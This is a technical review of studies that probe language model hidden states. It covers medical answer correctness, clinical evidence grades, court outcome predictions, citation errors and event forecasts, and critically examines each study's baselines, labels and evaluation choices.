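| Questions from MedMCQA | 0.21 |

Medical specialty made little difference to the probe's performance, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use one probe across a whole hospital. The loss in performance from a change of question style may be somewhat larger than it appears, because the researchers used the test questions to choose the best layer for each style. They kept the layer fixed for the new question sets. When they rewrote MedMCQA questions in MedQA's format, they found that format did not explain the drop in performance, so the probe may depend on other features of a question set, such as how the question writers invent wrong answers.

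Mishra and colleagues found that the raw probe scores were "severely miscalibrated", whereas Vankadaru and colleagues report a low ECE. The amount of training data may explain part of the difference. Mishra and colleagues trained their main probe on only 800 question-and-answer pairs, so it may have overfitted and given extreme scores.

The test closest to real use involved 84 unedited questions posted online by members of the public and answered by verified clinicians. The probe's robustness to different writing styles carried over to these questions. But the sample was small, and the probe assessed one proposed answer at a time, with the correct ones drawn from the clinicians' replies. A chatbot's advice to a patient can also be wrong because of something the patient left out, such as another medicine they take.

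## Reading the strength of clinical evidence

A correct answer to a medical question can rest on strong or weak evidence. A doctor may want to know whether a recommendation comes from several large trials or from one small study, and a probe for correctness does not measure that. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tests whether a probe can grade the evidence behind a claim and whether the model can state the same grade. The probes graded evidence far better than the models did. But they seem to have relied mostly on the wording of the claims, and most of the grades they were trained on came from a program that itself works by counting words.

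### Evidence strength and truth

Well-supported claims are more likely to be true, but some turn out to be false. National guidelines used to recommend compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs of stroke patients. In 2009, a trial of about 2,500 patients found clots in 10% of those who wore thigh-length stockings and 10.5% of those who did not. The stockings also caused more harm. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) call this a medical reversal, in which a randomized trial finds that an established practice is no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, they counted 396 reversals among 3,017 randomized trials.

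If a model trained only on texts written before 2009 had recommended the stockings, its advice would have matched the guidelines, and a probe trained on exam answers would probably have rated it correct. A measure of evidence strength could have shown the doctor that few trials had tested the stockings in patients with a recent stroke. A treatment can also work even though only one small study supports it.

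GRADE, the most influential of medicine's formal systems for grading evidence, has four levels of certainty, which are high, moderate, low and very low. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* defines the level as how certain reviewers are that the true effect lies in a particular range or on one side of a threshold. Reviewers give one rating to all the evidence on each outcome, so the same drug can have high-certainty evidence for lowering blood pressure and low-certainty evidence for preventing strokes. Randomized trials start at high and observational studies at low, according to NHMRC's *Assessing certainty of evidence*, an Australian government guide. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as biased methods, imprecise estimates or conflicting results, and can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect.

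The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel that assesses screening and other preventive care, grades services with letters that combine the size of the net benefit with how certain the panel is about it. In its *Grade Definitions*, an A means high certainty of a substantial net benefit, and a C means at least moderate certainty that the benefit is small. A D means moderate or high certainty that a service has no net benefit or does more harm than good, so the evidence behind a D can be as strong as that behind an A. Only the letter I means that the evidence is insufficient.

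### Where the grades came from

Tayebi Arasteh used software to collect 45,134 short claims from six public sources. Four of the sources supplied 20,611 claims with grades. Tayebi Arasteh converted these grades to a common scale that uses GRADE's four level names, but none of them is an actual GRADE rating.

| Source | Graded claims | Median length | Origin of the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trialstreamer, a database of trials | 19,870 | 22 words | Automated bias score, ranked against other trials |
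| List of medical reversals | 395 | 130 words | "High" unless the list indicates otherwise |
| Community Preventive Services Task Force (CPSTF), on public health programmes | 224 | 15 words | Strength of the panel's finding |
| USPSTF | 122 | 9 words | Letter grade |

Trialstreamer supplies 96% of the graded claims. *Trialstreamer* (Marshall, Nye and colleagues, 2020) describes software that finds reports of randomized trials and estimates each trial's chance of having a low risk of bias. The estimate comes from a logistic regression on the words and short phrases in the title and abstract. Its AUROC against human reviewers' judgements was 0.80, but as a yes-or-no test it found fewer than half of the trials that reviewers rated as low risk. Marshall and colleagues intended the score for ranking search results.

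Tayebi Arasteh graded the top quarter of trials by this score as moderate, the middle half as low and the bottom quarter as very low, because a fixed cut-off would have put almost all the trials in one grade. A trial's grade therefore depends on which other trials are in the sample. Adding thousands of better trials could lower a claim from moderate to low even if its own evidence had not changed. The score also covers only one of the problems that GRADE reviewers consider, and only for a single trial.

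The claims themselves contain little information about the strength of their evidence. One of the study's examples, graded very low, compares the roughness of polished and glazed surfaces but doesn't mention how many samples the researchers tested or how they assigned them. An expert who did not know the trial could hardly grade its evidence from that sentence.

Tayebi Arasteh graded all the reversals high, assuming that each practice had strong support before the trial that overturned it. But Herrera-Perez and colleagues point out that doctors adopt many practices based on non-randomized data or biological plausibility, and under GRADE, such observational evidence would start at low. The reversals are also easy to recognize from their wording, because each is a long summary that includes the result of the failed trial, and most contain the phrase "This is a reversal of". They make up 395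 of the 513 high-grade claims, so a classifier can recognize most of that grade without assessing any evidence.

Similar grades from the two task forces also count as different strengths of evidence. A strong CPSTF finding against a programme counts as high, but a USPSTF recommendation against a service counts as very low. Insufficient evidence counts as low for CPSTF and very low for USPSTF.

### The probe's grades and the models' grades

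The study covered 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Twelve are general-purpose models, six have extra medical training, and four learned to write out their reasoning. For each claim, the probe read the hidden state h at the last token. With four grades, the probe needs a set of weights w and a constant b for each one:

p(grade k) = exp(w_k·h + b_k) / sum over all four grades j of exp(w_j·h + b_j)

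With only two grades, this formula reduces to the sigmoid probe. Tayebi Arasteh trained the probes on 14,425 claims, chose the layer on another 3,093 and tested them on a further 3,093. The AUROC is the average of four values, each measuring how well the probe separates one grade from the other three. The median AUROC across the 22 models was 0.718, with a range of 0.695 to 0.757.

The models also had to grade each test claim themselves by naming one of the four levels. They did this once without examples and once with eight labelled examples, two for each grade. Without examples, six of the 22 models gave no usable grades, because either more than half of their answers contained no grade or more than 80% of their grades were the same. Tayebi Arasteh excluded these models from the comparison. The table gives medians for the rest.

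| | Probe | Stated grade, no examples | Stated grade, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47% | 22% | 22% |
| Rank correlation with the labelled grade | 0.34 | −0.03 | 0.08 |

Guessing at random among the four grades would be right 25% of the time, so the model's stated grades look worthless and the probe looks much better. In a typical comparison, the probe was right and the model wrong on 1,126 claims, while the reverse was true on 354.

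But random guessing is too easy a standard. The test set has 77 high, 761 moderate, 1,501 low and 754 very low claims, so someone who always answered "low" would be right 48.5% of the time. That is slightly better than the median probe, and only two of the 22 probes clearly beat it.

This also affects the excluded models. Tayebi Arasteh argues that leaving them out makes the measured gap conservative, but whether it does depends on which grade those models favoured. A model that answered "low" to everything, for example, would have been about as accurate as its probe.

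Accuracy is also a poor measure of the stated grades, because it depends on where a model draws the line between grades. A model that ranked the claims almost perfectly but put each one a grade too high, leaving the high ones at high, would be right only on the 77 high claims, or 2.5% of the test set. The real models' rank correlations are near zero, which rules this out. These correlations are better evidence than the 22% accuracy that the stated grades do not follow the labels.

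Accuracy on individual grades depends heavily on which labels a model tends to choose. When the models had no examples, the probe was about 40 percentage points more accurate than they were on claims graded low and very low, but 14 points less accurate on those graded moderate. On claims graded high, the probe was 51 points more accurate than the models with no examples and 20 points less accurate than the models with eight.

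### What the probe picks up

As a text baseline, Tayebi Arasteh trained a classifier on counts of words and short strings of letters in each claim, giving more weight to rarer ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.789, higher than the probe for any of the 22 models. A classifier given both the hidden states and the text classifier's score did not beat the text classifier alone for any model, and scored 0.056 lower on average.

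How Trialstreamer calculates its scores is a likely reason. The text classifier's task was largely to predict the output of another word-counting program, although the classifier used only one sentence and the other program used the title and abstract. A phrase that raises the bias score can appear both in that sentence and in the title or abstract. Counting words is therefore close to the right method for predicting these labels, and medical knowledge may help little.

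The drop from combining the two is also a sign of overfitting. The combined classifier could have scored 0.789 by giving the hidden states no weight, but it scored lower because it learned patterns in the training claims that did not hold in the test claims. This method therefore gained nothing from the hidden states, but they may still contain information that the words do not. Hidden states have added information in other tasks, including Ghosh and colleagues' tests on mathematics and trivia.

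The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had the best probe, with an AUROC of 0.757. In the same family, the figure fell to 0.704 at 14 billion parameters and was 0.725 at 32 billion. Overfitting might explain this too, because Qwen3-0.6B has hidden states of 1,024 numbers and Qwen3-14B has 5,120, so the larger model's probe had five times as many weights to learn from the same claims. Tayebi Arasteh suggests instead that small models stay closer to surface word statistics, which a linear probe can read easily. Either way, one would not expect this pattern if the probe drew on medical knowledge. Extra medical training did not reliably help either, and the reasoning models' probes did slightly worse.

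After Tayebi Arasteh removed the part of the probe's score that the text classifier could predict, the remainder had a rank correlation of only 0.114 with the grade. The study describes this as not significant in any of the models, which is strange because, across 3,093 claims, a correlation of that size would normally be about six standard errors from zero. The probe's score may therefore contain a little information beyond word counts.

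Tayebi Arasteh also compared pairs of claims with different grades to see which method ordered them correctly more often. The text classifier was ahead by 8 to 9 percentage points, whether or not the claims had similar wording. The collection contained almost no pairs with different grades and almost identical wording, which would have been the most informative because counting words cannot separate them.

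The probe used more than the most obvious features of a claim. Its overall AUROC was 0.718, which was 0.113 higher than that of a classifier using length, hedging words and word frequency. Within a single grading source, though, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.599. Easy recognition of the high grade may account for much of the difference. If the probe separated high-grade claims perfectly, the other three grades would need to average only (4 × 0.718 − 1) / 3, or about 0.62, to produce the overall figure.

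### Other frameworks and topics

A probe that detected evidence strength in general should still work on grades from a different grading system. To test this, Tayebi Arasteh trained a probe on two of the three systems (Trialstreamer, CPSTF and USPSTF) and tested it on the third. The median AUROC was 0.520, slightly below the 0.531 obtained with shuffled labels.

This shows that nobody should apply the probe to claims from a new source, but it is weaker evidence about what the models represent, because the three grading systems define their grades differently. Even a perfect detector of evidence strength would do poorly if one system graded strong evidence against a practice as high and another graded it as very low. The training sample is also small, since the two task forces provide at most 346 claims when Trialstreamer is left out.

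For unseen medical topics, the median AUROC was 0.580, but individual topics ranged from 0.387 for excessive alcohol use to 1.00 for cardiovascular disease. Some topics come almost entirely from one source with its own typical grades, so a probe can score well on them by recognizing the source. The perfect score therefore does not necessarily mean that the probe detected the strength of the evidence on heart disease.

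### Is the probe detecting truth?

Grade and truth are correlated across the whole collection, so the probe could be mistaken for a truth detector. Because of the many reversals, 396 of the high-grade claims are false and 117 are true. A direction fitted to the grades separates true from false claims with an AUROC of 0.842.

To check, Tayebi Arasteh built a balanced set using Evidence Inference, a collection of trial results. Each significant result gives a true claim, such as that vitamin A increases serum iron, and reversing the effect gives a false one. Both count as low-grade in this set because they rest on a single trial. The set had 2,000 true and 2,000 false claims at the low grade, and 117 of each at the high grade. The grade direction predicted truth with an AUROC of 0.504, no better than guessing, and the truth direction predicted the grade no better.

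The probe therefore detects something other than truth, but it is much less certain that the models represent evidence strength as a separate property. In the balanced set, nearly all low-grade claims are trial results from Evidence Inference, while the high-grade ones are task-force findings or reversals. The probe told the two grades apart almost perfectly (0.999), but it could do this by recognizing the source. Since each grade contains equal numbers of true and false claims, a probe that recognized only the source could not predict truth across the set.

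Tayebi Arasteh also reports an angle of 90° between the grade and truth directions. Almost any two unrelated directions would give a similar result, as with Miao and Ungar's accuracy and confidence directions. Among low-grade claims, a probe for truth reached a median AUROC of 0.585. That test had only 34 claims, so the result could easily be due to chance.

### Steering and flagging weak claims

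If the models used the grade direction to decide how certain to sound, pushing the hidden state along it should change their stated certainty. Tayebi Arasteh tried this on six models, pushing the hidden state either way by up to its average length. The effect was larger than that of a random direction in three of the six models, and the average difference was not significant. We would expect this if the direction mainly reflects how a claim is worded, but the models may have another signal of evidence strength that does affect their answers.

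The study proposes using a probe to flag claims with low or very low grades for a doctor to check. The median AUROC was 0.692, so the probe could help decide which claims to check first.

The flag is less useful as a yes-or-no test. Its median accuracy was 70.6%, but 72.9% of the test claims were weak, so flagging every claim would have been right more often. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was between 0.2 and 0.3. Assigning every claim a 72.9% chance of being weak would give a score just under 0.20 (0.729 × 0.271).

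Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that a text classifier flags weak claims about as well as the probe does. A hospital would have good reason to prefer the classifier, which can check text from any model, including closed ones. Either method would need new labelled examples before a hospital could use it on chatbot advice, which is phrased very differently from a sentence in a trial report.

### A fairer comparison

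Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models carry a signal of evidence strength that they do not express. The main comparison cannot establish this, because the probe and the model were prepared so differently. The probe was trained on 14,425 labelled claims, from which it could learn that about half of all claims are low, that high ones are rare, and roughly where the boundaries between the bands lie. The model was given at most eight examples, and these misrepresented how common each grade was: they included as many high claims as low ones, whereas only 2.5% of the test claims were high. A model could not determine from medical knowledge alone that a particular trial fell into the bottom quarter of this sample.

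A minimal correction would recalibrate the stated grades on the same training claims. Each grade a model states would be replaced with the most common labelled grade among the claims it described that way. This would close the 25-point gap in accuracy even if the stated grades contained no information about the evidence, because all four would become "low", which gives an accuracy of about 48.5%.

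This would not repair the ranking, where the probe has a real advantage. To test ranking fairly, researchers could record the model's probabilities for all four grade names and fit a small regression to them on the training claims. They could also fine-tune the model on those claims to state the grades. Tayebi Arasteh accepts that fine-tuning might narrow the gap and describes the measured gap as an upper bound.

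Without examples, no model's stated grades had a rank correlation above 0.094 with the labels, and with eight examples the highest was 0.177. These correlations are too low for a reader to rely on any of these models to grade a single sentence from a trial report. The results are less informative about whether models can grade the evidence for well-known treatments, since the two task forces provide under 2% of the graded claims and the results pool all the sources. The study also did not test any closed models.

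The case for hidden knowledge is much weaker. The text classifier had no medical training beyond the labelled claims and did better than every probe. A model's hidden states have to carry information about the words in its input, so a probe can recover a pattern in the wording of the user's claim even if the model has no information about the trial.

A stronger test would use better labels, such as GRADE ratings from published systematic reviews. Researchers could pair claims about the same drug for two outcomes, one with strong evidence and one with weak, and match the wording closely enough that a text classifier would do little better than chance. They would also need to explain the scale to the model and keep all claims from a given review in either the training set or the test set. Doctors could grade the same sentences to show how much a knowledgeable reader can tell without looking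 up the trials. If a probe did well under those conditions and the model's recalibrated grades did not, that would be good evidence that the model had retained information about the strength of the evidence that its grades did not reflect.

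## Catching wrong predictions of court outcomes

Courts publish their decisions, so researchers can check a predicted court outcome much more reliably than they can grade medical evidence. Santra, Datta and Ghosh (2026), in *Peeking Inside LLMs*, used predictions labeled right or wrong to train detectors that catch small open models' errors. Reversing the flagged predictions raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. However, each prediction had only two possible outcomes, so a detector could produce this gain by learning to predict the court's decision, whether or not the model was uncertain.

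Little other evidence comes from law, where Santra and colleagues call the use of internal signals to check answers "largely underexplored". The only other probe study on legal text appears to be Zhang and Ashley's *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026), in which they look for legally important facts in hidden states. Neither study tests advice to a client.

### The detectors

Santra and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model had to answer "Violation" or "No-Violation" for cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and "Accept" or "Reject" for appeals to the Supreme Court of India. The models answered without written reasoning or random sampling.

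Santra and colleagues mistakenly describe the Indian task as predicting bail decisions. Malik, Sanjay and colleagues (2021), in *ILDC for CJPE*, built the dataset from Supreme Court cases of every kind between 1947 and 2020. Its labels record whether the court accepted an appeal or petition, so the results are not specific to bail.

The detectors read the model's activity at the first token of its answer. Santra and colleagues took this activity either from the feed-forward network or from the attention component. They used the middle layer, the last layer, the average of three layers around the middle, or the average of the last three, which makes eight feature sets in all. Each detector is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units, so it can learn combinations of features that a linear probe can't. It learned from 60% of the training cases (about 3,050 Indian and 4,260 European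 ones), and another 20% determined when to stop training. The remaining 20% gave these AUROCs for the averaged feature sets:

| Features | Llama, India | Mistral, India | Qwen, India | Llama, Europe | Mistral, Europe | Qwen, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, middle three layers | 0.921 | 0.893 | 0.753 | 0.905 | 0.900 | 0.772 |
| Feed-forward, last three layers | 0.951 | 0.934 | 0.952 | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.853 |
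| Attention, middle three layers | 0.942 | 0.901 | 0.756 | 0.908 | 0.872 | 0.798 |
| Attention, last three layers | 0.922 | 0.929 | 0.954 | 0.919 | 0.890 | 0.883 |

Single layers gave similar results. The lowest score was 0.649, for Qwen's middle feed-forward layer on the Indian cases. These scores are higher than almost any in the medical studies.

The detectors did worse on the separate test sets. Llama's best detector for Indian cases, which has an AUROC of 0.951 in the table, flagged 85% of the wrong predictions in its test set but also 34% of the right ones. If the detector's scores follow bell curves, these rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.85.

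Differences between the training and test cases may explain part of the drop. The European training cases end in 2013, and the test cases begin in 2014. In the Indian data, the court rejected 62% of appeals in the training cases and half in the test set. If a model picked its answers at random, "Reject" would be right 62% of the time on the training cases and "Accept" 38%, so a detector that recognized only the model's answer would have an AUROC of 0.62. On the test set, the same detector would have an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance.

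### Reversing and withholding predictions

Santra and colleagues used the detectors either to replace each flagged answer with the opposite one or to withhold it and return "not sure". The table shows the results for feed-forward features from the last three layers.

| Model and court | Accuracy, unaided | Accuracy, flagged answers reversed | Accuracy, flagged answers withheld | Share of cases answered when withholding |
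|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, India | 54.8% | 74.9% | 84.5% | 43.4% |
| Mistral, India | 58.8% | 70.3% | 77.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen, India | 59.2% | 75.7% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| Llama, Europe | 55.2% | 69.2% | 71.4% | 56.0% |
| Mistral, Europe | 61.3% | 72.3% | 82.2% | 52.9% |
| Qwen, Europe | 54.1% | 65.2% | 66.2% | 70.2% |

The figures for Llama on European cases may contain a copying error, because Santra and colleagues report identical figures for a different feature set.

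The study's most prominent result is Llama's accuracy of 84.5% on the Indian cases, which the system reached by answering 659 of the 1,517 test cases and withholding its answers to the other 858. About 580 of the withheld answers were wrong, but about 280 were right, which is a third of all the right answers Llama had given. With the other three averaged feature sets, accuracy after withholding was 78 to 79%. The feature set behind the 84.5% result was still a reasonable choice, because it also had the highest AUROC before the final test.

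In the European test cases, the court found a violation 65.8% of the time, so always answering "Violation" would have beaten all three unaided models, as well as Qwen with its flagged answers reversed. The highest accuracy from reversing flagged answers, across all models and feature sets, was 75.1%, for Llama with attention features from the last three layers.

### Two possible outcomes

With a yes-or-no question, as in the pneumonia example, the model's answer and the probability of each outcome together give the chance that the answer is right. A detector can get the answer from the model's activity at the answer token. It then needs only q, an estimate of the probability that the appeal succeeded:

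chance that the prediction is right = q if the model answered "Accept", and 1 − q if it answered "Reject"

A detector that predicts the court outcome itself and flags answers that disagree would work just as well if the model had chosen its answer by coin toss, even though the model's hidden states would then contain no sign of doubt about that answer. An error detector for four-option medical questions can't so easily double as a classifier of the correct answer, because ruling out a wrong answer still leaves three options.

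Reversing the flagged answers worked, which suggests that the detectors detect more than a model's doubt. A model that always picks the outcome it considers more likely never estimates its chance of being right at below 50%. An estimate close to 50% would be a reason to withhold the answer but not to reverse it. Yet about two thirds of Llama's flagged answers on the Indian cases were wrong, as were about 80% of Qwen's. Qwen's answers were therefore right more often after the detector reversed them (80%) than when it left them alone (74%).

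The better estimate may still come from the model. A model might be so biased towards the word "Reject" that it gives that answer even when its hidden states favour the appeal. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) distinguishes a wrong judgment from a right one that the model expresses wrongly, and warns that reading the hidden state is not enough to tell which of them caused an error.

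Santra and colleagues do not report how often each model gave each answer, so the size of any such bias is unknown. A simple test would be to apply Platt scaling to the model's output probability for "Accept", which can correct a general preference for either answer. If this raised accuracy as much as the detector did, most of the detector's gain would come from removing the bias. The study reports no output probabilities, stated confidence or calibration figures.

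### Comparison with text classifiers

The most informative baseline would be a classifier that predicts the outcome from the case text alone. Researchers could use the formula above to convert its forecasts into probabilities that the language model was right, then compare their AUROC with the detector's. If the two were equal, there would be no need to assume that the detector measures the model's uncertainty. If the detector did better, researchers could then group cases with the same text-based forecast and check whether the detector separated right predictions from wrong ones within each group.

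Another useful test would be to train the same small network on the same hidden states, but with the court's decision as the label. If this worked as well as training on correctness, the detector would need nothing from the model except its answer and information about the case. Santra and colleagues ran none of these tests.

Earlier work allows a rough comparison. Malik and colleagues trained several text classifiers based on XLNet, a 2019 language model, using the same 5,082 Indian training cases and 1,517 test cases. The classifiers were 75.1 to 76.3% accurate, while reversing reached at most 74.9% for Llama and 75.7% for Qwen.

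*Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras, 2019) introduced the European dataset and tested classifiers on the same split. The precision and recall it reports, averaged over the two outcomes, imply an accuracy of about 74% for a classifier that counts words and phrases and about 86% for a version of BERT adapted to long documents. The BERT figure is well above the 75.1% that Llama reached with reversed answers.

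This comparison is somewhat unfair to the detectors, which were trained on fewer cases. Two methods with similar accuracy may also get different cases right, so combining them might help. But someone who only wanted to predict these outcomes could do as well or better with a text classifier from 2019 or 2021 and no large language model.

A text classifier can also withhold uncertain answers. *Node Classification With Integrated Reject Option* (2024) describes one that does this, using the text of the Indian cases and the citations between them. A fair test of Llama's 84.5% accuracy would compare it with a text classifier's accuracy on the 43% of cases where that classifier is most certain.

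### Do the case texts give the result away?

A client wants a forecast before the court decides, but courts wrote all of these texts after deciding. For the Indian dataset, Malik and colleagues deleted the closing lines that announce the decision but kept the rest of the judgment, including much of the court's reasoning. BERT was most accurate when given the last 512 tokens of the remaining text, at 67%, compared with 58 to 64% for other parts. Five legal experts read 56 of the texts and identified the outcome correctly 94% of the time on average. Lawyers probably could not forecast Supreme Court appeals this well from the papers filed beforehand.

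*Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (2024) reduces this problem by extracting only the facts, statutes and precedents from the Indian judgments. The European dataset contains only the facts of each case. But in both, the facts come from the court's own judgment, and the court may have selected and described them to support its conclusion.

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured how much such wording reveals about the outcome in decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal. They used 33,158 claims, each with a short summary of the facts written by a language model that was told to leave out the outcome. Even so, expert readers found signs of the outcome in 25.6% of the test claims.

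The scores here are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each outcome (win, loss and other) and averages the three results. A classifier using 5,000 three-word phrases scored 62.3. With only the 200 phrases that seemed to reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to", it scored 56.1. Law PhD students who read the same summaries scored about 51.

The giveaway phrases alone were therefore enough for most of the classifier's performance, but when Watson and colleagues removed them and retrained the classifier, the score fell only to 61.6. They conclude that the remaining text contains useful legal information. It may also contain giveaways they missed, since a language model chose the 200 phrases. In a check of 30 phrases, a law professor agreed with the model's choices 53% of the time, and a PhD student 67%.

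Leakage could also come from training data, since many of these judgments are public and a language model may have seen their outcomes. The unaided models' accuracy of 54 to 61% suggests that they recalled few outcomes, but a detector could still pick up traces of memory that did not affect their answers.

If a judgment contains clues to its result, a wrong prediction may mean only that the model missed them, and a detector trained on thousands of judgments can learn to spot them. A client's account of a dispute before trial would not contain these clues, so the detectors may perform worse in practice. To find out how well they work without the clues, researchers would have to test them on claim forms and other documents written before the decision, but these are rarely public.

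### Legal facts in hidden states

A probe could check the individual facts on which legal advice depends, rather than the whole prediction. CATO, a standard catalogue for US trade-secret disputes, lists 26 factors, which are typical facts that favour one side. For example, the plaintiff's case is stronger if the plaintiff took security measures, and weaker if people could learn the secret by taking the product apart. If a model's summary of a client's file left out the security measures, a probe might show whether the model's hidden states contained that information.

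Zhang and Ashley tested whether probes can detect these factors. They had one language model write short passages in varied business settings and two others check the labels. This produced 6,992 passages that each express a factor and 901 that express none. Human reviewers agreed with the labels on 217 of 220 passages. The researchers then averaged the hidden states over each passage and trained a linear probe for each factor. At the best of three layers, the AUROC was between 0.998 and 1.000 for all 26 factors in all three models, which had about 2 to 8 billion parameters.

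A text baseline using single words and pairs of words was also nearly perfect. The passages are two to four sentences long and state the factor directly, so certain words probably reveal it. Real case files are much longer, and the parties may dispute whether the plaintiff took any security measures.

Zhang and Ashley also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. The best single feature for each factor had an average AUROC of 0.94 to 0.95 at the middle layer, and the best five together reached about 0.99. Five random features scored 0.53 to 0.58.

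In the smallest model, the same feature was the best predictor of two factors: whether someone could reverse-engineer the information and whether the defendant had done so. The distinction matters to a lawyer, and a feature that responds to both may be tracking the topic of reverse engineering. To separate legal meaning from wording, Zhang and Ashley suggest using passages with similar words but different legal facts, such as one where someone other than the plaintiff takes the security measures.

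### Fabricated citations

A probe could also check the citations in a draft. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked nine open models for references on 50 computer science topics, without a search engine. They checked 108,000 references against a database and, where the result was doubtful, against the web. Qwen2.5-32B was one of the most accurate models in prompts that asked for 15 references, but it got every detail right in only 8% of its references. It got the authors right in 13%, the title, venue and year each in about 40%, and the DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) in 54%.

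Chen and colleagues then fed Qwen's references back into it with tags around each field and trained linear probes to detect errors in the authors, title, year, venue and DOI. Each probe read the hidden states at the tokens of its own field and was tested on topics absent from training. The probes had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92 on their own fields and 0.46 to 0.59 on other fields.

They conclude that Qwen represents errors in each field differently. This does not seem to hold equally for all models, because probes for Mistral-Small-24B transferred noticeably better between fields. Qwen's probes may also have failed to transfer for a simpler reason. A probe for author errors could learn which names are likely to appear in accurate references, which would not help it judge a year.

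This explanation is plausible because the AUROC was already fairly high in the first few of Qwen's 64 layers, where hidden states still mostly reflect the words themselves, and the probe for years did best at layer 2. Chen and colleagues also report no text baseline. Such a baseline can be strong. In one task in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), the label depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed database, and a predictor based only on which identifier appeared had an AUROC of 0.98.

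Chen and colleagues also tried to reduce errors by switching off the neurons most associated with them. This raised accuracy from 76.3% to 82.8% for titles and from 17.5% to 23.7% for authors, while switching off random neurons lowered accuracy in all five fields. But each condition covered only about 100 references, so the gains could be due to chance. Accuracy for years and venues also fell when they switched off the neurons for those fields.

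These probes may not work on case law. A legal citation has different parts, such as the names of the parties, the court, the year, and the volume and page of a law report. If errors in these parts are as separate as in Qwen's references, each part would need its own probe. The training data would have to include obscure genuine cases as well as famous ones, or a probe could succeed by recognizing famous names. All citations of the same case should be kept together in either the training set or the test set, and a text baseline should use the same citations. Researchers would also need to test the probes on citations in ordinary legal prose, since a draft has no tags marking where each part begins.

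Invented cases are also much rarer in recent ChatGPT drafts than errors were in Qwen's references, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. A probe with an AUROC of about 0.88 might catch 80% of false citations while flagging 20% of genuine ones. If 50 of 1,000 citations were false, it would catch 40 and flag 190 genuine ones. Looking up each case in a good database would usually be more reliable.

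A probe might be more useful for checking whether a real case supports the argument a draft cites it for, because a database lookup can't settle that. Chen and colleagues' probes don't address this problem. To study it, researchers would need lawyers to read the cited cases and label the misrepresentations. The researchers would then have to test whether hidden states predict those labels better than the text of the draft and the case does.

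## Probing a model that forecasts events

A doctor's prognosis and a lawyer's estimate of a client's chance of winning are both forecasts. Dai, Teehan and colleagues point out in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) that a perfect system could answer a factual question with certainty, but some events are partly random. One wrong forecast is therefore weak evidence of bad judgement, and it takes many forecasts to show whether the probabilities are right.

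*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest probe study of a forecasting model. Its probe was much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. However, the two ranked forecasts equally well, so simple recalibration of the stated confidence might have closed most of the gap. The researchers also changed the evidence in the prompt to see whether the probe, the stated probability and the written reasoning responded.

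### The forecaster and its questions

The main experiments used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of the open model Qwen3-8B with extra training in forecasting. The questions came from OpenForesight, a collection built from news reports. One question was which court would hold the first hearing for a rapper charged with a terror offence. A prompt typically contains a question, some background and summaries of five news articles. The model reasons in writing, gives a short answer and states the probability that the answer is right. Another language model then compares the answer with what happened.

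Because these questions have many possible answers, a probe can't succeed as easily by predicting the outcome itself, as Santra and colleagues' detectors could with court decisions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which introduced the collection, describes retrieving only articles published at least a month before the outcome. Some articles may still reveal the outcome, because newspapers report certain events late.

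The model was right 86 to 94% of the time when an article mentioned the correct answer and 26 to 33% of the time otherwise. Its overall accuracy was about 37%, which implies that the articles mentioned the correct answer for roughly 12% of the questions. A predictor based only on whether an article mentioned the correct answer would have an AUROC of about 0.63. Part of a probe's success could therefore come from detecting when an article nearly answers the question, which a patient's notes or a client's file will rarely do.

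### Three ways to pool hidden states

The probes in earlier sections mostly read one token. Sarfati and colleagues instead pooled the hidden states h₁ to h_N of all N tokens in the prompt and the reasoning. The simplest method is to average them and apply a linear probe to the result:

m = (h₁ + … + h_N) / N

p = sigmoid(w·m + b)

In a long prompt, an average can drown out the few tokens that matter. An attention probe, which the research group EleutherAI has proposed as an alternative to averaging, learns how much weight to give each token:

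aᵢ = exp(q·hᵢ) / sum over all tokens j of exp(q·hⱼ)

m = a₁h₁ + … + a_N h_N

The weights aᵢ add up to 1, and tokens whose hidden states lie farther along the vector q get larger weights. Training adjusts q together with w and b.

A covariance probe measures which features occur together. Two learned matrices, L and R, each compress a hidden state to 64 numbers. The probe multiplies every number in the first set by every number in the second and averages the products over tokens:

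C = (1/N) × sum over tokens i of (L·hᵢ)(R·hᵢ)ᵀ

p = sigmoid(sum of all entries of W × C + b)

Here C is a 64-by-64 table, and W contains a weight for each entry. Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling* introduced the method for models of DNA. Averaging over tokens loses information about whether two numbers in the hidden state are high at the same token. Suppose one number is 1 at tokens about an appeal, and another is 1 at tokens about a rejection. In an article about a court rejecting an appeal, both are 1 at the same token and 0 at the next. In an article about a pending appeal where one side rejected a settlement, each is 1 at a different token. Both numbers average 0.5 in each article, but their average product is 0.5 in the first and 0 in the second.

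The covariance probe is not linear in the hidden states, because it multiplies them together. It also has over 500,000 weights, compared with about 4,000 for the averaging probe.

### Calibration of the probe and of stated confidence

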